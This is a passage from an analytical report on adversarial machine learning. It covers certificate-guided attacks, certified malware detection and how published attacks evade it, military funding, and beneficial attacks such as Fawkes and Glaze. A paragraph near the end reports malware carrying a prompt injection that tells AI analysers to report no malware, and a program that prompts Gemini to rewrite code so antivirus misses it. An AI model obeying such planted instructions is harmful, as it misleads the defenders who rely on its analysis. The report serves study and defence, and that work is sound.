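For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the new attack also found the smallest alteration of any attack 54% of the time according to the text, but 63% according to the table. The table is probably right, because its percentages for the four attacks add up to 101%, which rounding can explain. With 54% they would add up to 92%. But 63% cannot be a share of all the images that at least one attack altered successfully. The new attack succeeded on 52% of images and PGD on 91%, so if both attacked the same images, the new attack can have been best on at most 57% of the images altered. The 63% must leave out some images on which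 the new attack failed.

The team repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on a larger network trained with MACER, a method meant to enlarge certified radii. At σ = 0.25, both attacks succeeded on every image, so their medians cover the same images. The new attack's median was 0.83, 19% lower than PGD's 1.03. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, but it casts some doubt on the explanation. The alterations were typically about 24 times as large as the network's certified radii, so skipping the excluded zone cannot have helped much. Unless the wrong answers had far larger radii than the right ones, part of the gain probably came from other features of the attack, such as how it limits step size.

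Cullen's team argue that publishing any kind of certificate carries this risk. Apart from smoothing, they tested only interval-bound certificates on one small MNIST network. They did not test Lipschitz certificates or fully explore the settings of either attack. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the attack or a detailed reply to it.

### The same attack with and without certificates

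Two 2023 papers isolate the certificate's contribution better, because they compare the same attack with and without it. Binghui Wang co-wrote both, so they are not independent of each other, but Cullen's team had no part in either. In both papers, the attacker computes the certificates instead of reading published ones.

*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) attacks networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The attacker can add or remove links, up to 20% of the original number, to make the network misclassify as many nodes as possible. A node's certificate is the number of link changes that cannot alter the label the network gives it, so the attacker gives more weight to nodes with small certificates.

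The table shows the percentage of nodes that the network still classified correctly on Cora, a standard citation dataset. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| How the attacker weighted the nodes | Attack on a trained model | Attack on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 71 | 62 |
| At random | 75 | 65 |
| By number of links | 70 | 61 |
| By centrality in the graph | 70 | 60 |
| By certificate | 66 | 55 |

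Random weights weakened the attacks, and rules of thumb based on a node's position strengthened them only slightly. Weights based on the certificates lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with equal weights, so the certificates contain information that an attacker can use.

*A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) reports a similar effect in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. One model labelled 94.4% of pixels correctly on unaltered photographs from the Pascal VOC benchmark. PGD reduced this to 39.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, and PGD guided by certificates reduced it to 30.9%. The ordinary attack thus lowered accuracy by about 55 percentage points, and the certificates lowered it by about 9 more. Across all settings, guidance improved the attack by an average of 13.9% in relative terms and took 11% more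 computing time.

An attacker's certificates can be very rough, because the attacker needs only a rough ranking of weak and strong pixels, not a proof. Qu and colleagues used eight noisy copies of each image. At the error rate that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter allowed, even a unanimous vote of eight copies gives a lower bound of 42%, which is too low to certify anything. But the ranking does have to be roughly right. When Qu and colleagues tried a different estimation method with very few samples, the guided attack did slightly worse than the unguided one, leaving 41.6% of pixels correct.

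Guidance was less useful when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. The guided attack imposed the chosen label on 95.3% of pixels, compared with 96.5% for an existing attack designed for that purpose. A small radius shows that an answer is easy to change, but not what it will change to. This matters in a benefits office, where a fraudster usually needs to match one specific claimant.

The guided attack can also help defenders. Qu and colleagues used it to generate examples for adversarial training, and the resulting model was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate under attack than one trained on ordinary PGD examples.

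### How much access does the attacker need?

The certification-aware attack follows the model's gradients, and computing them in these experiments required having the model itself. Anyone who has the model can also run the certifier, so a published certificate gives them no information they could not compute. Publishing certificates matters mainly for attackers who can send inputs and read outputs but do not have the model.

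*Et Tu Certifications* does not test an attacker who sees the certified radii but lacks the model. In its closest experiment, the attacker had the model and the vote shares but had to guess the noise level σ. The attack still worked, and in some conditions a guess 50% too high led to smaller alterations. To measure the harm from publishing the radii, an experiment would have to compare two groups of attackers without the model and show the radii to only one group.

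Qu and colleagues also tested attackers without the model, but these attackers saw a confidence score for every pixel and used the scores to calculate the radii. Qu and colleagues note that commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision return confidence scores. Guidance again made the attack stronger for the same number of queries, but attacks without the model were much weaker. At an ℓ2 budget of 10, the guided attack left 52.9% of pixels correct, compared with 13.7% for an attacker who had the model. It also needed about 37,500 queries per image in its standard setting, which would take more than five weeks on a service that allowed each account 1,000 queries a day.

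An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model and designing alterations against it that may also fool the real one. The evidence that this works is mixed. Wang and colleagues designed graph alterations against one type of network and tried them on another. Under the four attacks, the second network's accuracy was between 66% and 76%, only 2 or 3 percentage points higher than the first's. In image segmentation, by contrast, Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which transferred attacks reduced pixel accuracy by only 3% to 5%.

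### Do smaller alterations do more harm?

Cullen's team treat the size of an alteration as a proxy for how easily a person or a program would notice it, but they did not test whether anyone did. The CIFAR-10 result is unlikely to make a difference to a human reviewer, who would probably miss the alteration at either size. If the change is spread evenly over the image, a median of 0.92 shifts each colour value by about 4.2 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.83 shifts it by 3.8. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the shifts are even smaller, at 1.3 and 0.7 levels. A program that looks for tampering could be more sensitive than a reviewer, so the reduction might matter if the program's threshold lay between the two sizes.

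The benefits agency has less reason to worry, because people who wear wigs or hold up stolen photographs already make changes far larger than 0.92. Making those changes 10% smaller would not affect whether they succeed.

A system that checks certificates also limits how far the attacker can shrink an alteration. In the new attack, a wrong answer counts as a success if its radius is above zero. Suppose the system from the earlier example abstains unless it can certify an answer at 0.5. If the attacker starts with a wrong answer certified at 0.6, moving back towards the original by 0.1 could lower the radius to 0.5. The attacker can then be sure of shrinking the alteration from 2.0 only to 1.9, not to 1.4. A smaller alteration might make the system abstain and lead to a human review. The attack is therefore most useful against systems that display a certificate but act on the answer whatever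 its radius.

The time saved is easier to connect to harm, at least for attackers who alter many images. At the CIFAR-10 speeds for σ = 0.5, altering 100,000 images would take about 15 hours with the new attack and 60 hours with PGD. That difference might matter to a spammer, although renting four machines to run PGD would also cut the time to about 15 hours.

### Releasing only the answer

Keeping the radius secret does not protect a smoothed classifier that publishes its vote shares, because the radius depends only on those shares and σ, and anyone who knows them can calculate it. Keeping σ secret as well would not help much, because research models commonly use a few standard values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the attack can work with a rough guess. Lipschitz certificates have the same weakness, because anyone who knows the network's Lipschitz constant can calculate the radius from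 published class scores.

Cullen's team therefore propose that systems release only the predicted class, without vote shares or scores. They expect this to make attacks considerably harder, though a determined attacker could still build a substitute model. They leave tests of the measure's effectiveness to future work.

Qu and colleagues consider a more drastic defence, removing the information from the model altogether. They reject it because the model would have to give every label the same confidence, so its answers would be random guesses. Their objection is correct for that defence, but it does not apply to a system that keeps its confidence scores internal and releases only the class.

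Even then, an attacker who can send many inputs can estimate how stable an answer is by adding noise to the image and counting the answers that come back. Query limits slow this down. Abstentions also reveal information, because a refusal suggests that the input is close to a decision boundary. A deployer could stop this leak by making the system always answer, but would then lose the guarantee that depends on abstention. That seems worse than giving the attacker a hint, because the agency would again be acting on answers that small alterations could have changed.

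Secrecy also deprives people who rely on the model of useful information. Someone who sees only the predicted class cannot tell a near-unanimous vote from a narrow one, and an auditor without the radii cannot check whether the model is less robust for one group of claimants than for another. These people are often not potential attackers, so the radii can be shared with them selectively. A caseworker can see the radius on an internal screen while the claimant sees only the decision, and an auditor can examine the full distribution of radii under a confidentiality agreement.

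An agency could also publish a model's verified robust accuracy on a test set, with its distance and budget, at little risk if it keeps the radii of individual inputs internal. The attack needs the radius of the input that the attacker is altering, and this summary figure does not include that radius.

The conflict is harder to avoid when a user may also be an attacker. A company that sells malware detectors to the public cannot show radii to honest customers while hiding them from a virus author who buys a copy. It could reveal less by showing only whether an answer is certified at a fixed budget. But an attacker who saw that a wrong answer was certified at 0.5 could still reduce the alteration by 0.5, knowing the answer would stay wrong. If the detector runs on the customer's own computer, the company gains little by hiding even that result, because a buyer who extracts the model can compute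 the radii.

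## How much does published research help attackers in military, cyber and fraud settings?

Antivirus companies sell their detectors to anyone who pays, including people who write malware (malicious software). A malware writer can install the product, test successive versions of a program against it and release one that it doesn't detect. Research on attacks and defences is public, so the malware writer can also read about how such detectors work before starting.

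Benchmarks use fixed test sets, so they don't capture well how attackers can change their methods in response to a new defence. Attackers can ignore the perturbation budget in the defence's paper, and those without access to the model can train a substitute and design their attack against that. They also need to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 41% after five attempts and 88% after twenty.

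### Counting edits to a file

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference between two program files by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It uses edit distance because distances between pixel values have no useful equivalent for programs. A program file is a sequence of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so adding 0.1 to one of them is meaningless. Inserting a single byte near the start also shifts every later byte, so a position-by-position comparison would count almost the whole file as changed.

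Their method is a form of randomised smoothing that deletes bytes instead of adding noise.

1. The developer trains MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on files with randomly chosen bytes missing.
2. For a new file, the program makes 1,000 copies and deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, for example 99.5%. MalConv classifies what is left of each copy, and the majority decides.
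3. Another 4,000 copies give μ, a cautious lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote. The procedure allows a 5% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If both classes need half the votes to win, the certified radius in edits is

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

Suppose p is 99.5% and an attacker substitutes 100 bytes. In 61% of the copies (0.995 to the power of 100), the random deletions remove all 100 altered bytes, leaving copies indistinguishable from those of the original file. The attack can change the votes of only the other 39%. If "malicious" had 95% of the votes before and lost all 39%, it would still have 56%. With 139 altered bytes, fewer than half of the copies would be free of them, so the method could not certify even a unanimous vote. Insertions and deletions weaken the bound less than substitutions do, so the formula covers them too.

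Huang and colleagues tested this on Sleipnir2, a dataset of Windows programs they assembled largely from public sources. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% for MalConv without smoothing. For 91% of files, it was correct and certified against up to 128 edits. They also ran a commonly used set of YARA rules, hand-written patterns for recognising malware, and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could therefore avoid most of those matches with changes that the certificate covers.

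The results were worse on VTFeed, a larger dataset from VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files with dozens of antivirus products. At a deletion rate of 99%, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9%, and the median certified radius was 68 bytes. (The paper's text gives the largest loss on this dataset as 7 percentage points, but its own table shows 12.)

Checking a 1 MB file with 1,000 copies took about 9 seconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, scanning 100,000 such files would take about ten days. Nearly all of that time was spent deleting bytes in unoptimised code, so engineers could probably reduce it a great deal.

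Certificates for malware detectors can also favour one class, which image certificates rarely do, because attackers want malicious files to look harmless and seldom want the opposite. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious, and retuned MalConv to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median certified radius for malicious files rose about fourfold, from 137 edits to 578, while the radius for harmless files fell to 10. The detector missed about as much malware as before, so the added protection barely reduced its accuracy.

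### What the attacker can still do

If the detector flags a malicious file with a certificate of 128 edits, it will also flag every version of that file within 128 edits. The certificate does not help with malware that the detector misses in its original form, which was about 7% of the malicious files in Sleipnir2. If a malware author has ten unrelated programs that resemble the test files, at least one has about an even chance of getting through unaltered.

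Attackers can also make more than 128 edits. Huang and colleagues tried five published attacks that alter a program without changing what it does. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentages of files that escaped detection, first on Sleipnir2 and then on VTFeed. In the last column, the attacker designed the alteration against the ordinary detector and then tried it on the smoothed one.

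| What the attack changes | Median edits | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector | Smoothed detector, using a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| An obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Position of pieces of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8 / 94.1 | 56.7 / 74.5 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9 / 96.0 | 85.3 / 43.9 | 2.9 / 1.0 |
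| Material added from harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2 / 76.2 | 54.1 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 |

Only two of the attacks were small enough to be covered by a certificate of 128 edits, and they hardly ever fooled even the ordinary detector, so the certificate mostly rules out attacks that already failed. The attacks that worked made more than a hundred times as many edits. Smoothing often reduced their success, but in two cases it made the detector easier to fool. Huang and colleagues suggest that very large changes can obscure the signs of malice. They call certifying against changes of thousands or millions of bytes an open challenge.

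(For these tests they used a deletion rate of 97%, at which the method can never certify more than 22 edits. Strictly, then, even the 58-byte attack was outside the certificates of the detector they attacked.)

The table also gives a rough measure of how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker. The code-moving attack, when designed against the ordinary detector, escaped the smoothed detector on 0.4% of Sleipnir2 files. Huang and colleagues then adapted the attack to smoothing, using a method explained in their paper, and ran it with full access to the smoothed model. It succeeded on 56.7% of files. The experiment does not separate the effect of the published method from the effect of having the model, but an antivirus customer can have both. The attack that adds material from harmless programs needed neither, because it worked almost every time without adaptation.

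Later methods have not closed this gap. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the input, because long texts can lose more words and remain recognisable. On language tasks, this increased the median number of inputs inside the certified region by up to thirty orders of magnitude. That could amount to only about five extra edits in a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more. The experiments did not include malware.

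In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) address metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code without changing what it does. Because processing raw bytes takes too much computation, they describe each file by 2,381 features, such as how often each byte value occurs and which software libraries the program loads. They sort the features into groups of about 50 and make 50 copies of the description. From each copy they remove a random fifth of the groups, then add noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They classify the file by a vote across the copies.

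A certificate on features could cover much larger changes to a file, but this deletion rate seems too low to support one. Any group the attacker alters is still present in 80% of the copies, and the added noise leaves most of that group untouched, so in the worst case most of the votes could switch. A proof that holds for any underlying classifier, like the one in *RS-Del*, would need a much higher deletion rate. Even with a sound proof, a deployer would need to know how far ordinary rewriting can move a file's features.

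### What military programmes publish

Defence agencies have funded some of the research on both sides of this argument. The US Army Research Office and an Australian government programme supported Huang and colleagues' work on malware. Cullen and colleagues, who argue that certificates do not yet make models secure, had funding from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group through the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator. One of them, Paul Montague, works for that agency. A defence ministry has good reason to pay for such criticism, because it would suffer the consequences if it trusted a certificate and an enemy found a way around it.

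Both papers appeared at open conferences, and Huang and colleagues released their code. Some of their materials remain closed, though not for military reasons. They used a closed-source implementation of the code-moving attack, and VTFeed's terms of use barred them from loading the data onto their university's computing cluster. Outsiders can therefore check the Sleipnir2 results more easily than the VTFeed results, although VTFeed is closer to what an antivirus company receives.

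In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a larger programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time, and a sound way to test them. Much of its output is public, including Armory, a platform for testing defences; contributions to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that IBM started for attacks and defences; and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in ordinary scenes.

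Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is closer to military operations. DARPA says the programme will build a red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses) to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems. DARPA has published these aims, but it would have little reason to publish the findings. Unlike a general tool for testing image classifiers, which is useful to many people, a report on how to blind a particular drone is useful mainly to whoever faces that drone.

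The same defence can protect a sensor and make a weapon more dependable, because the model's task is the same in both. Suppose an army trains a classifier to recognise trucks from the air, and its enemy paints patterns on trucks to hide them from the classifier. If the army hardens the model against such patterns, a surveillance drone can give better warning of an approaching convoy, and an armed drone using the same model will find and hit more of the trucks. Robustness research cannot help the first use without helping the second, since the certificate or training method concerns only the image and the label.

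Greater robustness could protect civilians if it stops an enemy from making a bus look like a military truck. But if the classifier already mistakes the bus for a truck, a certificate means that small changes to the image will not correct the error. Defences against patches carry a further risk because they train a model to ignore patterns added to an object, and a red cross on an ambulance roof is such a pattern. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but a red team could test for it.

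### What real attackers do

Most documented attacks on deployed models use cheaper methods than those in the research literature, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). The phishing pages mentioned earlier, with cropped, masked and blurred images, come from their work. According to Raff and colleagues, Apruzzese's group asks researchers to consider what an attack costs the attacker as well as whether it is possible.

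Malware authors can easily hide a program's contents by packing it, which compresses or encrypts the contents until the program runs. Raff and colleagues write that packing tools are easy to obtain and evade all modern antivirus systems. The second claim is probably too broad, since many antivirus products also monitor what a program does once it runs. But packing changes most of a file's bytes, far more than any certificate based on the number of edits would cover.

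Raff and colleagues also examined attacks that others had described as real-world or practical. They started with a public list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, removed cases that lacked details or involved only human effort, and added prominent papers. Only two of the eight resulting cases involved someone outside research allegedly exploiting a working system for gain, and neither involved small, computed perturbations. One was the theft from the Chinese tax office using stolen photographs and deepfakes. In the other, Google accused Microsoft's Bing in 2011 of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied.

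Two other cases show that research methods can work against commercial products. In one, people extracted a list of trusted software from an antivirus product made by Cylance, and found that the product accepted malicious files when text from that list was added to them. In the other, people trained a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter using information the filter left in emails, then used the copy to design messages that got past the original. Both groups reported the weakness they found to the company concerned. Raff and colleagues consider the risk from the second case low, because the filter was only one part of Proofpoint's detection system.

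The Cylance case suggests that ignoring published research can also harm defenders. Raff and colleagues describe the trick as a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek published in 2005. Researchers had since proposed several defences against that attack. Cylance's developers could have learned about the weakness from the same papers as an attacker.

Threat reports from 2025 describe attackers experimenting with language models, but so far with crude methods. Two of the programs they describe could be written without calculating a perturbation. *In the Wild: Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Check Point in June, described a malware sample containing a written instruction for any AI model that analysed it to report that it had found no malware. The instruction did not work on the models Check Point tried.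 In November, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

Vassilev and colleagues sound more alarmed, stating that attacks on machine learning have been demonstrated under real-world conditions and are steadily becoming more sophisticated and more harmful. Their introduction mentions vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes and stop signs that models misclassified as speed limit signs. These examples come from research, so they show that such attacks are feasible but not that criminals use them.

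Public evidence suggests that published attack research has given ordinary fraudsters little help. Attack code has been freely available for years, yet the fraudsters in documented cases still used wigs, stolen photographs and blurred images, so a lack of access to research is unlikely to be holding them back. Research is more useful to attackers who have a copy of the model, can repeat a successful attack many times, and have no easier way to defeat the system. Malware authors and states sometimes meet all three conditions, and states can also capture an enemy's equipment and study it.

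### What secrecy hides

This evidence probably understates how much attackers use sophisticated methods. An attack that fools a model completely triggers no alarm, and a company that discovers one may prefer not to publicise it. In the phishing study, about 2% of the pages were adversarial examples, but the sample included only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. This favoured clumsy attacks, because a well-designed attack would produce pages that the detector confidently accepted.

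White-box attacks also take more skill than disguises such as wigs, so the people able to carry them out are more likely to work for a state or a well-funded criminal group, and to hide what they did. In military settings, an army that fooled an enemy's sensor would want to do it again, and the enemy would not want to reveal the weakness. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that armies do not use these methods.

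Companies could reduce the uncertainty about fraud and malware by publishing the results of random audits, which would not reveal how their models work. If experts examined 3,000 accepted files or messages and found no evasions, a company could say with 95% confidence that evasions made up less than about 0.1% of what it accepted. A service that accepts a million messages a day could still let through up to 1,000 evasions daily, so a useful audit would have to be large or concentrate on the accounts where fraud is most profitable.

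## Who is worse off when a model becomes harder to fool?

Most of the attackers described so far want a model to fail for their own gain, but some people attack models for better reasons. A demonstrator may want to stop the police from identifying her, and a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the lender's model took his race into account. A beneficial attack is one intended to protect rights, privacy or accountability. A defence that stops fraudsters will often stop these people too.

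Robust models can also harm people who aren't trying to attack them. Training a model to resist attacks usually makes it somewhat less accurate, and accuracy drops much more for some kinds of input than for others.

### Three beneficial attacks

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They add that people often have no other way to resist such a system. At the time, anyone who wanted to opt out of the database of Clearview AI, which collects face images from the internet, had to send the company a picture of their government identification.

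Albert and colleagues give three examples of attacks that could do good. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A woman who suspects that a company trained a face recognition model on her photographs could use membership inference to find out whether she has grounds to sue. Altered images can protect people from identification. For instance, a photographer at a protest could change pictures before posting them so that software does not detect the faces. Model inversion recovers private features from a model's outputs. They suggest that such attacks could show whether a lender's decisions depend on race or gender, although what they describe, retrieving the model itself, is closer to model theft.

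Only the altered images are adversarial examples, so robustness research directly affects only that case. Developers use other methods, such as differential privacy, against membership inference. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that robust training can even make membership inference easier. Blocking membership inference can benefit the public as well as harm it. If a hospital has trained a model on patients with a stigmatised disease, membership inference could reveal who they are.

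### Resistance from outside the system

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) describes a wider class of countermeasures called protective optimisation technologies. People affected by a system use these from the outside, without the provider's cooperation, to remove, reduce, shift or expose a harm.

One case study concerns Leonia, a town in New Jersey where the navigation app Waze sent drivers through residential streets to avoid a busy highway. If the highway takes 12 minutes and the fastest route through town takes 10, the town has to add enough delay, for example with speed bumps, that every route through it takes at least 12. A program then finds the cheapest set of roads to alter, assuming that longer roads cost more.

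Making Waze harder to fool would not defeat this plan, because speed bumps actually slow traffic. It could defeat another method on their list, which uses fake devices to simulate a traffic jam. Of the 17 examples they collect, six rely purely on mathematical optimisation, as adversarial glasses do. Ten use rules of thumb, such as Uber drivers all switching off the app to push up fares, and one mixes the two. Defences against computed perturbations therefore threaten only a minority of these methods.

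People may also disagree about which of the methods are beneficial. The list includes spoofing a fitness tracker to get insurance benefits and doctors changing the codes on claims to get higher reimbursements, both of which an insurer would probably call fraud.

### An imagined arms race

Albert and colleagues also describe how defences could lead to more intrusive surveillance. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns, and the state hardens its models with a public toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. The protesters then put on 3D-printed adversarial glasses, and the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

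This scenario is hypothetical, although they call it "not-so-hypothetical". They cite research showing that the techniques exist, but no case in which a state and its opponents went through these steps. The last step also supports a different conclusion from the rest of their argument. The state turns to iris and gait recognition because the glasses work, so in this case successful evasion leads to more intrusive surveillance.

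During the COVID-19 pandemic, face recognition companies had to deal with millions of customers in masks. NIST tests in 2020 found that many existing algorithms did badly on masked faces, and that some developers soon submitted much better ones. A police force could benefit from that improvement without using any research on adversarial attacks.

Certificates would do little to help a state identify people in disguise, because masks and patterned glasses change an image far more than any current certificate covers. Empirical defences could matter more. An attacker usually needs to fool a model only once, but a protester avoiding identification has to get past every camera. If a disguise has an independent 95% chance of working at each of ten cameras, she has a 60% chance of passing all of them. If a better model reduces the chance at each camera to 80%, her overall chance falls to 11%.

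### Tools that protect photographs and artwork

Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade, all built by researchers at the University of Chicago, are beneficial attacks that anyone can download. Each makes small changes to pictures before their owner posts them. Fawkes (2020) alters photographs of a person's face so that a model trained on them learns the wrong features and later fails to recognise her. Glaze (2023) alters artworks so that an image generator trained on them imitates a different style. Nightshade (2023) is meant to damage the generator itself, for example by making it draw cats when users ask for dogs, which gives companies a reason not to take artists' work without permission.

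Several studies have found this protection unreliable. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, and found that a company could defeat them by waiting for better face recognition models and training those on the pictures it had already collected. It could also run the public tools on its own photographs and train a model to recognise people despite the changes.

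In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues got past Glaze and two other tools with simple methods, such as adding noise to a picture and running it through an ordinary upscaling program. Foerster and colleagues (2025) trained a network, LightShed, to detect and remove Nightshade's changes, and reported that it also worked against other tools. The Glaze team warns users that the tool's protection is not permanent.

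Robustness research contributed to these failures but was not always necessary. Training on altered pictures with the correct labels is a form of adversarial training, and some of the cleaning methods that Hönig and colleagues tried came from work on defending classifiers. But newer face recognition models defeated Fawkes although nobody had designed them to, and upscaling programs are made to sharpen pictures, not to defeat these tools. None of these studies depended on certified robustness. Without robustness research, the tools would probably have lasted longer in some cases, but they would still have failed.

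The main weakness of these alterations is that a person cannot change a posted photograph after a company has copied it, so the alteration has to work against every model that anyone trains in future. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many published defences, also co-wrote the first two of these studies. As with those defences, a protection tool's success against today's methods is no assurance that it will work against next year's. Telling users this probably helps them more than it harms them, because someone who trusts a broken tool may post pictures she would otherwise have kept private.

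### Can defences be kept to good uses?

Researchers can reply to Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) that the same defences protect patients and road users. *Adversarial for Good?*, their survey of researchers' impact statements, quotes one paper that gives a version of this reply, stating that no technique for improving robustness can be applied only where the impact is positive. Most of the statements treated robustness as good in any context, and those that named future uses mostly mentioned health care and autonomous vehicles.

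Nobody can publish a version of a general method such as randomised smoothing that works for medical scans but fails for face recognition. Methods designed for one task usually have a narrower range of uses. A technique for identifying people whose faces are partly covered has few uses in medicine, so its likely effects depend mostly on who wants to identify whom.

Even in face recognition, a robust model can protect the person in the picture. When a benefits office compares a claimant's photograph with the one on file, a robust face matcher makes it harder for a thief to claim in somebody else's name. The same network works against a protester when police use it to search for their face among millions. The deployer chooses the database and the purpose, and these determine whether robustness helps or harms the person. Albert and colleagues therefore direct most of their proposals, such as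 human rights checks on customers, at vendors, and do not ask researchers to stop working on defences.

### Unequal losses from adversarial training

A benefits office that adopts a robust matcher may treat some claimants worse than before. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly in the two hardest and two easiest classes. The paper's figures for cats vary by up to two points within the text. Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every image.

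| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack | Share of attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 | 33% |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 | 5% |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on the cat class by 23.5 points on unaltered images and raises it by 17.3 points under attack. If all errors are equally bad, cats are better off only when attacks make up more than 58% of cat images (23.5 / (23.5 + 17.3)). The threshold for cars is 6%. At an attack rate of 10%, which would be very high for most systems, adversarial training therefore reduces errors on cars but increases errors on cats.

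Xu and colleagues explain the difference with two classes whose inputs form bell curves, one of them more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Suppose the compact class is centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class on 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The best single boundary for unaltered inputs is at −0.78, where the model misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 3.0% of the spread-out one.

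Suppose an attacker can now move every input by 1 towards the other class. That is a full standard deviation for the compact class but only half of one for the other, so the compact class needs a larger increase in margin. The best boundary under attack therefore moves to −0.34, towards the spread-out class. On unaltered inputs, the error rate falls to 0.4% for the compact class and rises to 4.7% for the other. This happens because training minimises total errors under attack, regardless of which class they fall in.

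Ordinary networks are also less accurate on some classes than on others. Xu and colleagues describe these differences as negligible, but their ordinary network was wrong on 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports such gaps in ordinary models, and reports that adversarial training tends to widen them.

A later audit, *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), found the same pattern in many models. It scored each class in 22 published robust models by how far the correct answer's score exceeded the next highest. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. More robust models also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Some of this is expected, because doubling every class's score would double the gap without changing the proportions.

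These scores, which Shah and colleagues describe as certified, depend on a temperature setting that controls how confident the model appears. The researchers chose the setting so that the scores ranked models as ordinary accuracy did. A setting that made a model look almost certain of every answer would raise its scores without moving any decision boundary. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing classes than as proven distances.

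### Smoothing and small classes

Certified defences have the same problem. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers for each class. Developers of such classifiers add more noise to get larger certificates. The average certified radius counts wrong answers as zero.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy, weakest class | Accuracy, strongest class | Average radius, correct answers only | Average certified radius |
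|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |

The average certified radius is almost the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, but accuracy on the weakest class is half as high at σ = 1.0.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the loss to the shape of the region that the base classifier assigns to a class. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line, and another class occupies the rest. With σ = 1, 68% of the noisy copies of an input at the centre stay inside the interval, so the class wins the vote. With σ = 1.5, only 49.5% do, so the class loses the vote even at its centre and the smoothed classifier never returns it. A class whose region extends far in most directions keeps most of its votes.

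Training the base classifier on noisy images reduces the damage but does not remove it, and all the figures in the table come from classifiers trained that way. Without such training, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5 while one had 98%, which is close to the behaviour of the classifier described earlier that gives the same answer to everything.

### Groups of people

Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face identification system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but they tested for such disparities only on benchmarks of objects and house numbers, so their results are only indirect evidence about people.

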